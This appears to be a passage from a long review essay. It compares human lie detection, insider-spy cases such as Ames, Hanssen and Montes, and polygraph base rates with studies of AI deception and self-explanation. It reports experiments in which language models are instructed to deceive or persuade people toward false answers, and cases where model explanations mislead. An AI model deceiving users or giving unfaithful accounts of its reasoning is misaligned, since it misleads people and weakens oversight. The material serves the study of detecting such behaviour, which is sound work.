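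In Bond and DePaulo's data, judges correctly classified 61.34% of truths and 47.55% of lies. If half the statements are true, their overall accuracy is 0.5 × 61.34 + 0.5 × 47.55, or 54.4%. If 90% are true, it rises to 0.9 × 61.34 + 0.1 × 47.55, or 60.0%. But the constant-guess baseline rises from 50% to 90%, so someone who believed every statement would beat the judges by 30 points.

Their accusations would also be much less reliable. If 90 out of 100 statements were honest, they would catch about 5 of the 10 lies and mistake about 35 of the honest statements for lies, so roughly seven out of eight accusations would be wrong.

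The calculation assumes that judges stay as suspicious as they were in the laboratory. If they expected fewer lies, they would probably accuse fewer people, and so be right more often about truths and less often about lies. Levine and Serota (2025), in *A Fresh View of the Veracity Effect in Deception Research*, reanalyzed Bond and DePaulo's data, focusing on truth bias and the half-and-half design. Levine thinks an accuracy figure from one mix of truths and lies doesn't carry over to another, so the 54% figure is a poor guide to how often a manager is right about her staff.

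### Why judges fail

People might be bad at detecting lies because they look for the wrong signs, or because liars give off few signs. *Why do lie-catchers fail?* (Hartwig and Bond, 2011) tested both explanations by comparing the behavior that makes people seem dishonest with the behavior that accompanies lying.

The signs people relied on to judge whether someone was lying matched the actual signs of lying quite well. People often say that liars avoid eye contact, but eye contact correlated only weakly with their judgments of who was lying (−0.15). Those judgments correlated much more strongly with how incompetent (0.59) or ambivalent (0.49) someone seemed. Hartwig and Bond conclude that people rarely rely on the wrong signs, and that their accuracy is low mainly because liars and honest people behave so similarly.

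The signs may be even weaker than the published studies suggest. *The Science of Lie Detection by Verbal Cues* (Brennen and Magnussen, 2022) describes simulations of what the research would look like if journals slightly favored positive results and people could not use verbal or nonverbal signs to spot lies at all. The existing evidence was indistinguishable from the simulated results.

People's stated beliefs about lying are less accurate than their intuitions. In *I Told You So! Verbal cue beliefs are associated with truth detection*, Bogaard, Fieweger and Meijer (2026) asked 246 people whether liars use each of 17 features of speech, such as detail and contradiction, more than truth-tellers, less, or equally. On average, participants answered 5.5 of the 17 correctly, slightly fewer than the 5.7 expected from random guessing.

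Participants then judged four true and four invented stories about bad experiences such as accidents. They recognized 59% of the truths and 38% of the lies, an average of slightly below 50%. Those who knew more about the features rated true stories as slightly more credible than others did, but were no better at spotting lies. It made no difference whether participants watched, heard or read the stories. Bogaard and colleagues suggest that the useful features mostly indicate honesty, so knowing them helps people recognize true stories but not false ones.

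People also overestimate how well they detect lies, and this doesn't improve with age. *High confidence, low accuracy* (2026) compared 221 adults aged 18 to 36 with 109 aged 55 to 91, who watched videos of a person describing a picture either truthfully or falsely. Both groups did about as well as chance but thought they did better. The older adults were more confident in their judgments but no more accurate.

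### Honesty as the default

In *Truth Default Theory (TDT)*, Levine argues that people usually believe what they hear, without considering that it might be false, until something triggers suspicion. Levine thinks lie-detection experiments miss how people normally listen because the experimenter triggers suspicion by asking whether a speaker is lying.

People may catch almost no lies when nobody raises the possibility of lying. *Distrust, False Cues, and Below-Chance Deception Detection Accuracy* (Levine, 2021) gives the example of research assistants who pose as ordinary participants in psychology experiments. The real participants almost never suspect them. By this account, people catch far fewer lies in everyday life than the 47.55% that judges caught.

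Levine considers it sensible to believe people by default, because most people are honest most of the time and a few prolific liars tell most of the lies. Warning people that they may be lied to helps them catch more lies, but it also makes them disbelieve more honest people, and the two effects roughly cancel out.

He also thinks judges do slightly better than chance because a few people are terrible liars whom almost everyone catches, while for the rest, seeming honest has little to do with being honest. Bond and DePaulo's figures fit this idea. Judges mistook about 39% of honest statements for lies. If they accused ordinary liars at the same rate and always caught the terrible ones, about one liar in seven would have to be terrible for judges to catch 47.55% of lies.

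This explanation also suggests why some honest people seem dishonest whenever others judge them by their manner. Levine (2022), in *Content, context, cues, and demeanor in deception detection*, mentions autistic people, whose manner may strike others as deceptive. Watching them more carefully wouldn't help, since observers would see the same misleading manner more clearly.

### Getting above 70%

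The most serious objection to the 54% figure is that laboratory lies are unlike real ones. The National Communication Association (2009), describing a project led by Levine, noted that the studies behind the low figures are often not very realistic. Participants usually judge strangers telling lies that don't matter much. Bond and DePaulo left out studies in which the speaker and the judge already knew each other, and only about 12% of their groups had a special incentive to spot lies.

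Payment alone doesn't seem to make people good at detecting lies. In an experiment from *Why Don't People Lie More*, students recorded one true and one false video about a news event and earned more if viewers believed them. The viewers earned more for judging correctly, but still did little better than chance. The students had expected viewers to believe 67% of the true videos and 51% of the false ones, so they overestimated how well viewers could tell the two apart.

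Laboratory judges also lack information. Levine says that outside the laboratory, people discover most lies later, through a confession or other evidence. Researchers have therefore tried to give judges better questions, better material or more training. The table shows three methods that Brennen and Magnussen reviewed.

| Method | What it required | Reported accuracy | Main objection |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
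| Criterion-Based Content Analysis | A trained judge who checks a statement for features such as unexpected complications or admitted memory gaps | About 70% | Studies may overstate what human judges achieve, and the true figure may be nearer 58% |
| Cognitive Credibility Assessment | An interviewer who makes lying mentally harder, asks unexpected questions and encourages longer answers, plus training for the judge | About 70% | Another analysis of the same data found a much smaller benefit |
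| Assessment Criteria Indicative of Deception | A structured interview and, in one study, eight hours of training for experienced police officers | About 90% | Much of the data comes from one laboratory |

A method that looks good on average can still be dangerous to rely on in a single case. By one estimate, a judge who set Criterion-Based Content Analysis to catch 95% of lies would also label 75% of true statements as lies. If she set it to mislabel only 1% of true statements, it would catch fewer than 9% of lies.

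Brennen and Magnussen prefer a method called the strategic use of evidence, in which the interviewer at first hides what she already knows from the suspect. Suppose an employee claims to have visited a client on Tuesday, and his manager has already seen the client's visitor log. If she shows him the log at once, he can invent a story to fit it. If she first asks him to describe his whole day and shows him the log later, a liar may already have contradicted it.

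Levine similarly recommends investigating before interviewing, ignoring the speaker's manner, and asking questions whose answers the interviewer can check. In his research, people who saw a speaker questioned tended to believe the speaker more, without becoming more accurate, unless the questions drew out useful information.

This is good evidence that people can detect lies much more than 54% of the time, but they need time, background knowledge and usually some independent facts. Because the skill depends more on investigating than on reading people, it should carry over to machines fairly well. A manager who doubts an AI system's claim to have tested a program can look for the test results, just as she looked for the visitor log.

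A method that works for humans may still fail when an AI model uses it. In *The (in)efficacy of AI personas in deception detection experiments*, Markowitz and Levine (2025) gave an AI model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, interviews that people judge correctly more than 70% of the time. When the share of liars was realistic, the model was right 15.9% of the time. In interviews about cheating, it had judged more than three-quarters of the people to be lying. Under Park and Levine's formula, a judge this suspicious is least accurate when most people are honest.

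People can benefit from a more accurate AI lie detector, but they don't take full advantage of it. *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025) measured how well people and two AI models separated lies from truths, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The better model scored 0.90 alone, but people who saw its judgments scored 0.76. As the title suggests, they sometimes rejected the model's judgment when it confidently and correctly accused someone of lying.

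### False statements and lies

A statement can be false without being a lie. If a language model cites a book that doesn't exist, it may have been trying to mislead the user, or it may just have produced a plausible title. *How to Catch an AI Liar* (2023) notes that some definitions of lying require an intention to deceive, and that it's unclear what "intention" means for a language model. It's also possible to deceive someone using only true statements, as a car seller might do to a buyer.

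People are much better at spotting false claims than at spotting liars, at least when the claims are news. *Spotting false news and doubting true news* (Pfänder and Altay, 2025) combined 67 papers with 194,438 participants from 40 countries. People rated true news as more accurate than false news by a d of 1.12, whereas the difference between truths and lies in Bond and DePaulo's review was about 0.40. The measures aren't strictly comparable, but the gap is large. People were also better at doubting false news than at believing true news, which is the opposite of their bias when judging whether someone is lying.

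People can compare a headline with what they already know about the world, but they usually can't do this with a stranger's story about his weekend. Some AI falsehoods may therefore be easier to catch than human lies, if the user knows the subject and thinks to check. In *Automated Trust*, Levine (2026) applies truth-default theory to AI and argues that people don't consider whether information is true unless something triggers suspicion. He discusses students who used references that AI systems had made up.

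AI can also supply reasons for believing something false. Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025), in *Deceptive explanations by large language models lead people to change their beliefs*, studied 589 people who made 11,780 judgments about news headlines with the help of an AI system. Sometimes the system only labeled a headline true or false, and sometimes it also explained why. Its deceptive explanations changed people's beliefs more often than its honest ones did. They also misled people more than a wrong label alone, making false headlines more believable and true ones less believable.

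People found explanations with invalid logic less credible, which weakened the deception. An earlier version of the study, *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (2024), reported the same advantage for deceptive explanations over honest ones in a sample of 1,192. We can't tell from either version whether a human's false explanations would have worked equally well.

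### Human and AI deceivers on the same task

Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) did compare them in an experiment, reported in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*. They gave 888 people a ten-question quiz with two possible answers per question. Some took it alone, and the others chatted about each question with either a human or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a language model from 2024. On each question, the partner was randomly assigned to argue for the right or the wrong answer. Human partners earned more if they persuaded the quiz taker, and quiz takers earned more for correct answers. The quiz takers knew that their partner might be a person or an AI, and that the advice might be unhelpful.

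| Quiz takers' accuracy | Human partner | Claude |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Partner argued for the right answer | 78.0% | 82.4% |
| Partner argued for the wrong answer | 62.4% | 55.1% |
| Average of the two | 70.2% | 68.8% |

People who took the quiz alone scored 70.2%. So with human partners, the gains from good advice almost exactly offset the losses from bad advice. With Claude, people gained more and lost more, and ended up slightly worse off, though the difference could be due to chance because it is so small. They followed Claude to the wrong answer 45.7% of the time and a human 35.4% of the time.

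This is fairly good evidence that Claude was better than these people at talking others into false answers. It is weaker evidence that Claude's lies were harder to recognize, because nobody asked the quiz takers whether their partner was lying. Claude also wrote about 70 words per chat, compared with 14 for the humans, and seemed to gain some of its advantage by using words that express complete certainty, such as "totally". A human who wrote longer and more confident messages might have done better.

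The quiz takers became more wary of Claude. Its overall lead over the human partners started at about 13 points and shrank by about one point per question. Most of the decline came from questions where Claude argued for the wrong answer. People who stayed at least 80% confident in the right answer while Claude argued against it followed its advice less often afterwards (60.5% of the time, down from 72.6%). After the same experience with a human, people followed the advice about as often as before. Liu and colleagues think people had learned to discount the AI's arguments. It is unclear why they didn't do the same with humans, but humans were less persuasive to begin with.

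In a second experiment, DeepSeek v3, another language model, also misled people more often than humans did on the same types of question (34.7% versus 28.2%). The human figures came from the first experiment, so this comparison is less reliable.

### Spotting the AI that lies

*RogueAI* (Candussio, Ballarin and colleagues, 2026) tested lie detection more directly. Visitors to an Italian science festival questioned two chatbots about a fictional crime, such as a stolen bank password. Both ran on OpenAI's GPT-4.1, but one was told to tell the truth and the other was allowed to lie. Players could ask each chatbot up to four questions before choosing which to shut off. They chose the deceptive one in 235 of 415 games (56.6%).

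This looks slightly better than the 54% for human liars, but choosing between two suspects is easier than judging one, because the judge can compare them. Bond and DePaulo estimate that the average lie seemed 0.24 standard deviations less honest than the average truth. In the standard statistical model of such choices, a judge with that ability would pick the liar from a pair this often:

accuracy = Φ(0.24 / √2) = 56.7%

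Φ is the share of a bell curve that falls below a given point. The players did almost exactly as well with AI liars as this model predicts they would with human liars. The match is partly luck, since sampling error on 415 games is more than two points either way, and the players could ask questions, which most of Bond and DePaulo's judges couldn't do. But the result gives no reason to think that people are much worse at detecting lies from an AI than from a human.

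But the reasons for failure may be quite different. Human liars leave few signs, while the lying chatbot left several. It questioned the player about three times as often as the honest chatbot did (0.36 times per answer, compared with 0.12), and it used hedging words such as "perhaps" in 30% of its answers, compared with 17%. A simple statistical program using these habits and answer length identified the liar 75.6% of the time. Even always picking the chatbot with the shorter answers would have been right 60.8% of the time.

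Players mostly paid attention to what the chatbots claimed. Those who asked about specific facts of the case were right 52.8% of the time, compared with 59.5% for those who didn't. This doesn't contradict Levine's advice, because the players had no independent evidence to check the answers against. Players who directly accused a chatbot of lying were also less accurate, at 50.6% compared with 60.2% for other players, perhaps because they had already made up their minds.

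The program had an unfair advantage because it learned from hundreds of games, while many players probably saw only one. With feedback, people might have learned the chatbot's habits too, as they did with the model that answered questions about pictures. Those habits could be specific to GPT-4.1 and these instructions. Claude hedged less than the human partners in Liu and colleagues' quiz, so a user who had learned to distrust hedging would have been poorly prepared for Claude.

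In the party game Mafia, a few players secretly work against the rest and must lie to survive. *Hidden in Plain Text* (2026) compared transcripts of games between humans with those of games between language models, and found that the secret players were harder to identify when they were models. But a language model did the identifying, so we don't know whether people would also find the models harder to identify.

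## Identifying a disloyal employee in advance

In most lie-detection experiments, a judge watches a stranger for about a minute, whereas an employer can take years to decide whether someone is loyal. Intelligence agencies also check an applicant's past, interview his friends and give him a polygraph test, which records bodily reactions such as pulse and sweating while he answers questions. If people can recognize hostile intentions in colleagues, these agencies should be unusually good at it.

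An insider is someone with authorized access who uses it to harm the organization. In *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats*, Bunn and Sagan (2014) report that insiders committed or helped with every theft of nuclear material whose circumstances are known. They think insiders were behind the other thefts too, because nobody noticed the material was missing. Insiders could account for every theft even if only one worker in 10,000 ever stole anything, so this doesn't mean that many nuclear workers are thieves.

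### Three spies

US officials have published detailed reviews of three spies who worked undetected for years. Aldrich Ames of the CIA and Robert Hanssen of the FBI sold secrets to Moscow. Ana Montes, an analyst at the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), spied for Cuba because she objected to US policy in Latin America.

| | Ames | Hanssen | Montes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Years of spying | 1985–1994 | 1979–1981, 1985–1991, 1999–2001 | 1985–2001 |
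| Impression on colleagues | A heavy drinker whose wife had money | A devout, anti-communist father of six | An excellent analyst who kept to herself |
| Early warning from someone who knew them | November 1989 | August 1990 | April 1996 |
| Time from that warning to arrest | 4 years 3 months | 10 years 6 months | 5 years 5 months |
| What exposed them | Bank deposits that matched meetings with a Soviet official | Information that reached the FBI in 2000 | A search for an unnamed Cuban agent, which an investigator linked to her |

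Ames's colleagues could see many warning signs. *An Assessment of the Aldrich H. Ames Espionage Case* (Senate Select Committee on Intelligence, 1994) reports that one supervisor in Rome remembered him being drunk about three times a week. Between April 1985 and November 1993, Ames spent at least $1.4 million, while his take-home pay was about $336,000. He bought a house for $540,000 in cash and let colleagues believe that his Colombian wife came from a rich family. In a 1991 background check, one co-worker said he didn't think Ames was a spy but wouldn't be surprised if he turned out to be one. He then took the remark back because he thought Ames didn't fit the profile of a spy.

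Hanssen seemed an even less likely spy. According to the Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the FBI's Performance* (2003), he attended mass every day, had no problem with alcohol or gambling, and didn't spend ostentatiously. Colleagues noticed that he mishandled secrets and correctly judged him indiscreet. Some informally tried to keep the most sensitive secrets from him, but nobody at work concluded that he was a spy.

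Montes won one of the highest awards in US intelligence. *Review of the Actions Taken to Deter, Detect and Investigate the Espionage* (Department of Defense Office of the Inspector General, 2005) reports that one of her supervisors knew her politics leaned left but never questioned her loyalty. She passed several background checks and a polygraph. In the first check, in 1980, people who knew her called her loyal and very moral. They may well have been right, because Cuba didn't recruit her until 1984.

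An interviewer who knew each applicant's intentions would have caught only Montes, who was already working for Cuba when she joined the DIA. Hanssen began spying three years after he joined the FBI, and Ames had worked at the CIA for more than 20 years before he started. By his own account, Ames meant to sell some nearly worthless information once, for $50,000, to pay his debts. Less than a month after receiving the money, he gave the KGB, the Soviet intelligence service, documents identifying more than ten US sources, without asking for anything more. He later told a senator, "I'm still puzzled as to what took me to the next steps."

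Ames also told the FBI that he had left his first message open-ended so that the KGB would expect more from him. His plan may therefore have changed less than he claimed. But if his account is even partly true, the people around him would have had to predict a decision he hadn't yet made.

### Warnings that came early

In all three cases, someone who knew the spy reported a suspicion years before the arrest. A colleague of Ames told investigators in 1989 that Ames was living beyond his means. The colleague knew that Ames's wife didn't come from a wealthy family, and that Ames had known about the Soviet sources who had since been arrested. By January 1990, an investigator had found three large cash transactions. He then left for a two-month training course, nobody took over the case, and his managers gave him other leads when he returned.

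In 1991, a CIA officer in Bogotá reported, based on very limited information, that the family of Ames's wife was well known and financially stable. Ames also passed a polygraph that year, so investigators put the case on hold. One polygraph examiner wrote that he didn't think Ames was a spy, but added, "I am not 100% convinced because of the money situation."

Hanssen's brother-in-law, also an FBI agent, heard in 1990 that Hanssen's wife had found $5,000 in unexplained cash in a dresser drawer. He told a supervisor, who did nothing. The two men remember the conversation very differently, but the Office of the Inspector General concluded that the supervisor had heard enough to look into it.

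The co-worker who reported Montes in 1996 had less evidence. Intel Today's *Spy Quotes* (2020) describes his suspicion as a gut feeling, but he gave reasons. Montes opposed US policy toward Cuba, and she had arranged for officials to meet a group that had just visited the island. The day after the meeting, Cuba shot down planes belonging to an exile organization, and a member of the group then told the press that the US government shared the blame. Scott Carmichael, a DIA investigator, questioned Montes and others who knew about the meeting, and their accounts supported hers. Carmichael filed the interview away until he learned four years later that the FBI was looking for an unidentified Cuban agent. *On trail of a superspy on the payroll of Cuba* (Davis, 2007) reports that he eventually persuaded the FBI to open a case against her.

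These warnings are good evidence that people sometimes notice something is wrong with a colleague, but weaker evidence that people can recognize disloyalty, because two of the three were mainly about money.

The agencies were also slow to believe that one of their own could be a spy. After an earlier case, a presidential advisory board said that people in the CIA's Soviet division had been unable to "think the unthinkable" and suspect a colleague of spying. The FBI never opened even a preliminary inquiry into any of its own employees during the search that eventually led to Hanssen. Levine's theory that people believe others by default seems to describe even professionals whose job is to be suspicious.

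### The same signs in loyal people

After an arrest, reviewers search the spy's past for warnings, but they rarely search a loyal colleague's past as thoroughly. Behavior that was common in the office can then look like a sign of espionage. Ames's drinking is an example. He said a CIA counselor had told him his drinking wasn't serious compared with many other cases in his part of the agency.

The Ames investigation happens to include a comparison with an innocent person. In 1988, a CIA employee reported that an officer in the Soviet division was spending more than his salary could explain. The officer had known about some of the betrayed sources and often had trouble with polygraphs. After a year, an investigator established that the money came from his spouse's inheritance. The same investigator later handled the tip about Ames, who gave almost the same explanation, falsely claiming that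 his money came from his wife's family.

The FBI made a worse mistake while looking for Hanssen. It spent years investigating a CIA officer who sometimes behaved suspiciously, and it sent the Justice Department a 70-page report identifying him as a spy, but later cleared him. The investigators believed that an objective and scientific process had led them to him, which seems to have made it harder for them to change their minds.

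The three real spies also had little in common. Ames spent lavishly, Hanssen didn't appear to, and Montes was frugal. The Department of Defense Office of the Inspector General found that they did share poor interpersonal skills, a sense of intellectual superiority and a dour manner. Investigating everyone who fit this description would probably take up most of an intelligence agency's time.

### Ten spies among 10,000 employees

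If spies are rare enough, most of the people flagged by even a fairly accurate test will be innocent. The National Research Council (2003), in *The Polygraph and Lie Detection*, illustrated this with an imaginary agency that gives a polygraph to 10,000 employees, of whom 10 are spies. It assumed an accuracy score of 0.90, on the scale where random guessing scores 0.50. The students in the landing experiment scored 0.68 on that scale for the human pilot.

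The agency still has to decide how suspicious a result must be to count as a failure. The council compared a threshold at which most spies would fail with one at which most loyal employees would pass.

| | Catches most spies | Spares most loyal employees |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Spies who fail (true positives) | 8 | 2 |
| Loyal employees who fail (false positives) | 1,598 | 39 |
| Spies who pass | 2 | 8 |
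| Loyal employees who pass | 8,392 | 9,951 |
| Chance that someone who fails is a spy | 0.5% | 4.9% |
| Share of all employees classified correctly | 84.0% | 99.5% |

At the first threshold, 80% of spies and 16% of loyal employees fail, so a spy is five times as likely to fail. But the agency has 999 loyal employees for every spy, so the odds that someone who fails is a spy are only 5 to 999, or about 1 in 200. Evidence would have to be about 1,000 times as common among spies as among loyal employees to make guilt as likely as innocence.

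Human judges would do far worse without the machine. If they were as accurate as the judges in Bond and DePaulo's review, they would catch about five of the ten spies and accuse about 3,860 loyal employees.

The constant-guess baseline, which assumes everyone is loyal, is 99.9% accurate, higher than the test at either threshold. But an agency that relied on it would never catch a spy, and one spy can do enormous damage. Ten of the sources lost in the Ames case were executed. Investigating 1,598 loyal employees to find eight spies might be reasonable if investigations were cheap and harmless, but they are usually expensive and harm the people investigated, as happened to the CIA officer whom the FBI wrongly pursued.

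The FBI faced this choice after Ames's arrest in 1994, when managers in its national security division asked for random polygraphs of employees. Senior management refused, largely because of false positives, and Hanssen never took a polygraph in his 25 years at the bureau. Senior management was right about the false positives, even though the refusal looks foolish now. A polygraph might not have caught Hanssen anyway, since Ames passed two while he was spying.

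The agency could retest everyone who failed. If the errors on the two tests were unrelated, about 6 spies and 256 loyal employees would fail both. But the errors would probably be related, because someone who gets nervous when asked about foreign contacts is likely to get nervous again. Retesting can also clear a guilty person. Ames's 1991 test indicated deception about foreign contacts, so examiners brought him back four days later, and he passed.

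Testing fewer people helps more. In 1991, a joint CIA and FBI team listed 198 employees who had known about the betrayed sources, and prioritized 29 of them. If exactly one of those 29 was a spy, someone who failed the test at the first threshold would have about a 15% chance of being that spy, compared with 0.5% in the imaginary agency. But choosing the 29 required judgment as well as records. Members of the team admitted that it was more art than science, and that some names were on the list because of what one member called "vibes".

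### What gave them away

The evidence against Ames finally became strong enough in 1992, when investigators matched many of his bank deposits to his meetings with a Soviet embassy official. Loyal employees sometimes inherit money or fail polygraphs, but hardly any would repeatedly make large, unexplained deposits around the time of such meetings.

Hanssen also left traces that nobody looked at. He searched the FBI's computer system for his own name and address, and for the places where he exchanged packages with the Russians. The system could record such searches, but the FBI rarely checked the records unless it already suspected someone. It began investigating him only after it received information identifying him in late 2000, and arrested him about three months later. Fox News' *FBI Still Vulnerable to Moles 6 Years After Robert Hanssen Arrest* reports that the Justice Department's inspector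 general found the bureau still hadn't fully adopted measures to track suspicious behavior by employees, though it had set up a unit to look for spies.

Montes left much less evidence. She memorized secrets at work and typed them up at home, and she received far less money than Ames and Hanssen did. FBI agents who confronted her said that information from a senior Cuban intelligence official had implicated her. One US counterintelligence official said that "the only reason we caught her is because we got lucky."

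In these three cases, people who knew the spies gave early warnings, but investigators needed records or outside information to act on them. This suggests that both human and technical evidence have a role. *Seven Science-Based Commandments for Understanding and Countering Insider Threats*, which draws on 35 years of work at the Defense Department's personnel security research center and elsewhere, stresses social science and human factors over purely technological approaches.

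These reviews don't include spies who were never caught. Hanssen stopped spying in 1981 after his wife found him with a message from Soviet military intelligence. If he had never started again, he might have retired with a reputation as a loyal agent. Organizations are also reluctant to publish their failures. At the *Insider Threats Panel* (2017), Sagan said that guides to good nuclear security very rarely described the mistakes that had made the guidance necessary. So we don't know what share of spies get caught, or how long a typical spy goes undetected. Officials may have reviewed these three cases in detail partly because the spying went on for so long and did so much damage. If so, most spies who are caught may be caught sooner.

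### Hired under a false name

Some employers don't know whom they have hired. In July 2025, the US Justice Department announced that Christina Chapman, an Arizona woman, had been sentenced to eight and a half years in prison for helping North Korean workers get remote technology jobs at more than 300 US companies. The workers used Americans' stolen identities, and Chapman kept many of the companies' laptops at her home so the workers would seem to be logging in from the United States. The scheme ran for about three years and brought in more than $17 million.

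In June 2025, the department had also announced charges against four North Koreans accused of using remote jobs to steal cryptocurrency worth more than $900,000. Prosecutors said the four first gained their employers' trust.

These cases are weak evidence about how well people know colleagues they see every day, because the companies hired the workers remotely. But they show how easily a competent employee can pass as someone else. A company could learn more by checking the location of a worker's company laptop than by judging the worker's sincerity on a video call.

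### Predicting loyalty without reading minds

Most employees are loyal, and an organization can often rely on that without understanding each one's motives. In 2023, after classified documents leaked on the chat platform Discord, a Pentagon review found that the "overwhelming majority" of personnel with access to such information were trustworthy, according to ClearanceJobs' *DoD Concludes Jack Teixeira Security Review, Offers Follow-On Instructions* (2023). The review couldn't have counted undetected spies, but its conclusion is surely right. A manager who predicts that her next hire won't turn out to be a spy will almost always be correct.

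Institutions probably help make employees predictable. An employee tempted to sell secrets has to consider prison, the loss of his salary and pension, and what his family would think. He may also share the organization's aims, or at least want his colleagues to respect him. A manager can therefore predict his behavior from circumstances that affect nearly everyone, even if she knows little about what he privately wants.

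The spies' own statements offer some support. Hanssen said he would never have spied if he had thought the risk of detection was very great, and that detailed financial disclosure would have deterred him most. Ames said he might not have started if he had known that he would face a polygraph the following year. Both men had a reason to blame their agencies, but Hanssen's behavior fits his claim about detection. He stopped in 1991, when the Soviet Union was collapsing and a new search for spies was starting. He said he stopped out of guilt, but the Office of the Inspector General was skeptical.

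Montes is a harder case for this argument because law and incentives made her methods more predictable without making her loyal. Random bag checks helped persuade her not to carry documents out of the building, but she kept spying. She believed she was morally obliged to help Cuba. The week before her arrest, she noticed someone following her, but said she couldn't flee because she couldn't give up on the people she was helping.

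Insiders can also endanger an organization without being its enemies. Bunn and Sagan describe an incident in which explosives went off on the steel pressure vessel head of a nuclear reactor. The aim was apparently to send management a message, not to release radioactivity. Even if a manager had correctly judged that none of her workers wanted a nuclear disaster, the explosion could have caused one.

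The argument from institutions therefore explains why most employees behave well, but it doesn't help much in finding the few who don't. An employer who knows that one employee in 1,000 is a spy can predict the group's behavior very well but has almost no information about which employees are spies. For this reason, the Office of the Inspector General advised the FBI to replace a security program based on trust with one based on deterrence and detection.

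Some of these protections can also work for AI systems. An organization can limit the files a model may open, log what it does and require a second approval for dangerous actions. But a model has no pension to lose, and it isn't clear that the threat of punishment would affect it the way it affects people.

Catching one spy gives investigators little evidence about other employees, because employees differ in their histories and motives. The FBI, for example, learned little about Hanssen from arresting Ames. Finding a harmful goal in one copy of an AI model would be much stronger evidence about the other copies, because they share the same training and may well all have that goal.

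## Predicting a person or a model from its own explanation

An employer who can't tell what an employee or an AI system will do next can ask either one to explain a recent decision. The answer can mislead her even if nobody is lying, because people and models both give reasons that had little to do with what they did.

### Measuring what an explanation is worth

Computer scientists test explanations by measuring simulatability, or how well an observer can predict a model's output on a given input. The judge sees a question, the model's answer and a slightly changed question. She predicts how the model will answer the changed question, then reads its explanation of the first answer and predicts again. The explanation is worth the accuracy she gains:

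gain = accuracy with the explanation − accuracy without it

If a judge predicts a model's answers correctly 70% of the time without explanations and 76% with them, the explanations raise her accuracy by 6 percentage points. An explanation can improve her predictions without describing what happens inside the model. In many of these experiments the judge is another language model, and people don't necessarily gain as much from explanations as models do.

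Limpijankit, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks*, give the example of a user who asks a model whether dolphins swim. The model answers yes and explains that all aquatic animals swim, so the user expects it to say that starfish swim too. If it correctly says they don't, its explanation has led her to a wrong prediction. She would have predicted its answer better if it had mentioned the dolphin's tail and flippers.

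Limpijankit and colleagues applied this idea to longer answers. GPT-4 Turbo summarized news stories or gave medical suggestions, and explained how it had done so. Human annotators then checked whether its outputs for similar inputs contained what the explanations implied. For news, 81% to 89% of the implied content appeared, compared with 51% to 59% for medical suggestions. The annotators were checking explanations, not making predictions. The study also had no comparison without explanations, which matters because readers would expect a news summary to mention the main event anyway.

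### Seeing the whole formula

The most complete explanation of a model would be the exact rule it follows. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues tested whether people could use such a rule in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018). In four experiments with 3,800 participants, a simple formula estimated the prices of New York apartments. Some participants saw the formula and others saw only its estimates. The formula used two facts for some participants, floor area and number of bathrooms, and eight for others.

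Participants who could see the two-fact version of the formula predicted its estimates best. Those who saw the eight-fact version did worst, even worse than those who saw no formula. Their account of the model was complete and accurate, but it contained too much information for them to use.

Seeing the formula helped people predict the model but made them worse at correcting its large errors. The formula added $350,000 for every bathroom, so it badly overpriced an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. Participants who could see the formula gave estimates closer to that inflated price than those who couldn't. The difference almost disappeared in the last experiment, when a note pointed out that the apartment was unusual, which suggests that the formula had distracted people from noticing the number of bathrooms.

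### People gained confidence, and models gained accuracy

Language models explain themselves in sentences, which should be easier to use than a formula. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) reports a test with 28 volunteers. They saw GPT-4's answer to a yes-or-no question, such as whether a cheetah could outrun a car, and predicted its answer to a follow-up, such as whether a cheetah could outrun a sports car.

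The volunteers were right 61.4% of the time without explanations and 63.4% of the time with them, a gain of about 14 correct predictions out of 700. Their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. Seeing each question a second time may have caused some of that rise, but it was far larger than the gain in accuracy justified. The roommates in Swann and Gill's study also became more confident about each other without becoming much more accurate.

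The volunteers did best when the follow-up changed only a word of quantity, such as "all" to "some" (82% without explanations and 84% with them). They could often get these right by assuming that the model would give the same answer again. They did worst when the follow-up reversed an assumption, for example by supposing that France had a president instead of a king. Their accuracy on those was 36% without explanations and 40% with them, below the 50% expected from guessing.

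Explanations helped when they stated a rule that the model then applied to the follow-up. In other cases they drew attention to a detail that made no difference. One volunteer read an explanation comparing mail carriers with more dangerous jobs, concluded that the model would call police work dangerous, and changed a correct prediction to a wrong one.

The explanations helped much more when language models were the judges, raising a weaker model's accuracy by about 30 points and a stronger model's by about 15, though these averages also include explanations from two models other than GPT-4. Some of the gain may have come from the judges becoming more willing to guess. The weaker one started at 40.5% on one set of yes-or-no questions, which is hard to explain unless it often declined to answer. On the questions the volunteers also answered, the model judge agreed with a person only about 60%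 of the time. That is not much better than chance with two possible answers, so a model's gain is a poor guide to what a person would gain.

### A more favorable result

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, found that a model's explanations help predict its answers, but only models made the predictions. They collected explanations from 18 language models that had answered questions such as whether a patient has heart disease. Five models, some of them among the 18, then predicted each model's answer for a patient who differed in one or two respects, such as age. The study used 7,000 pairs of cases from seven datasets covering health, business and ethics.

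The explanations raised the model judges' accuracy by 3.8 to 10.8 points, depending on which model was explaining itself. Mayne and colleagues also divide the gain by the largest gain possible:

share of errors removed = gain / (1 − accuracy without the explanation)

A judge whose accuracy rises from 70% to 80% cuts her error rate from 30% to 20%, a reduction of one third. By this measure, the explanations reduced the model judges' errors by 11% to 37%.

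However, in 5% to 15% of cases the explanation was highly misleading: all five model judges predicted wrongly after reading it. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 could let a car continue into four men or make it swerve into four women. It chose to let the car continue, citing the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it made the car swerve into the men.

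The model judges mostly learned from the explanations how a sensible system might reason about the case. When Mayne and colleagues replaced some explanations with ones from an unrelated model that had given the same answer, the judges still got 88% to 95% of the benefit. The small remainder may come from the original model's special knowledge of itself.

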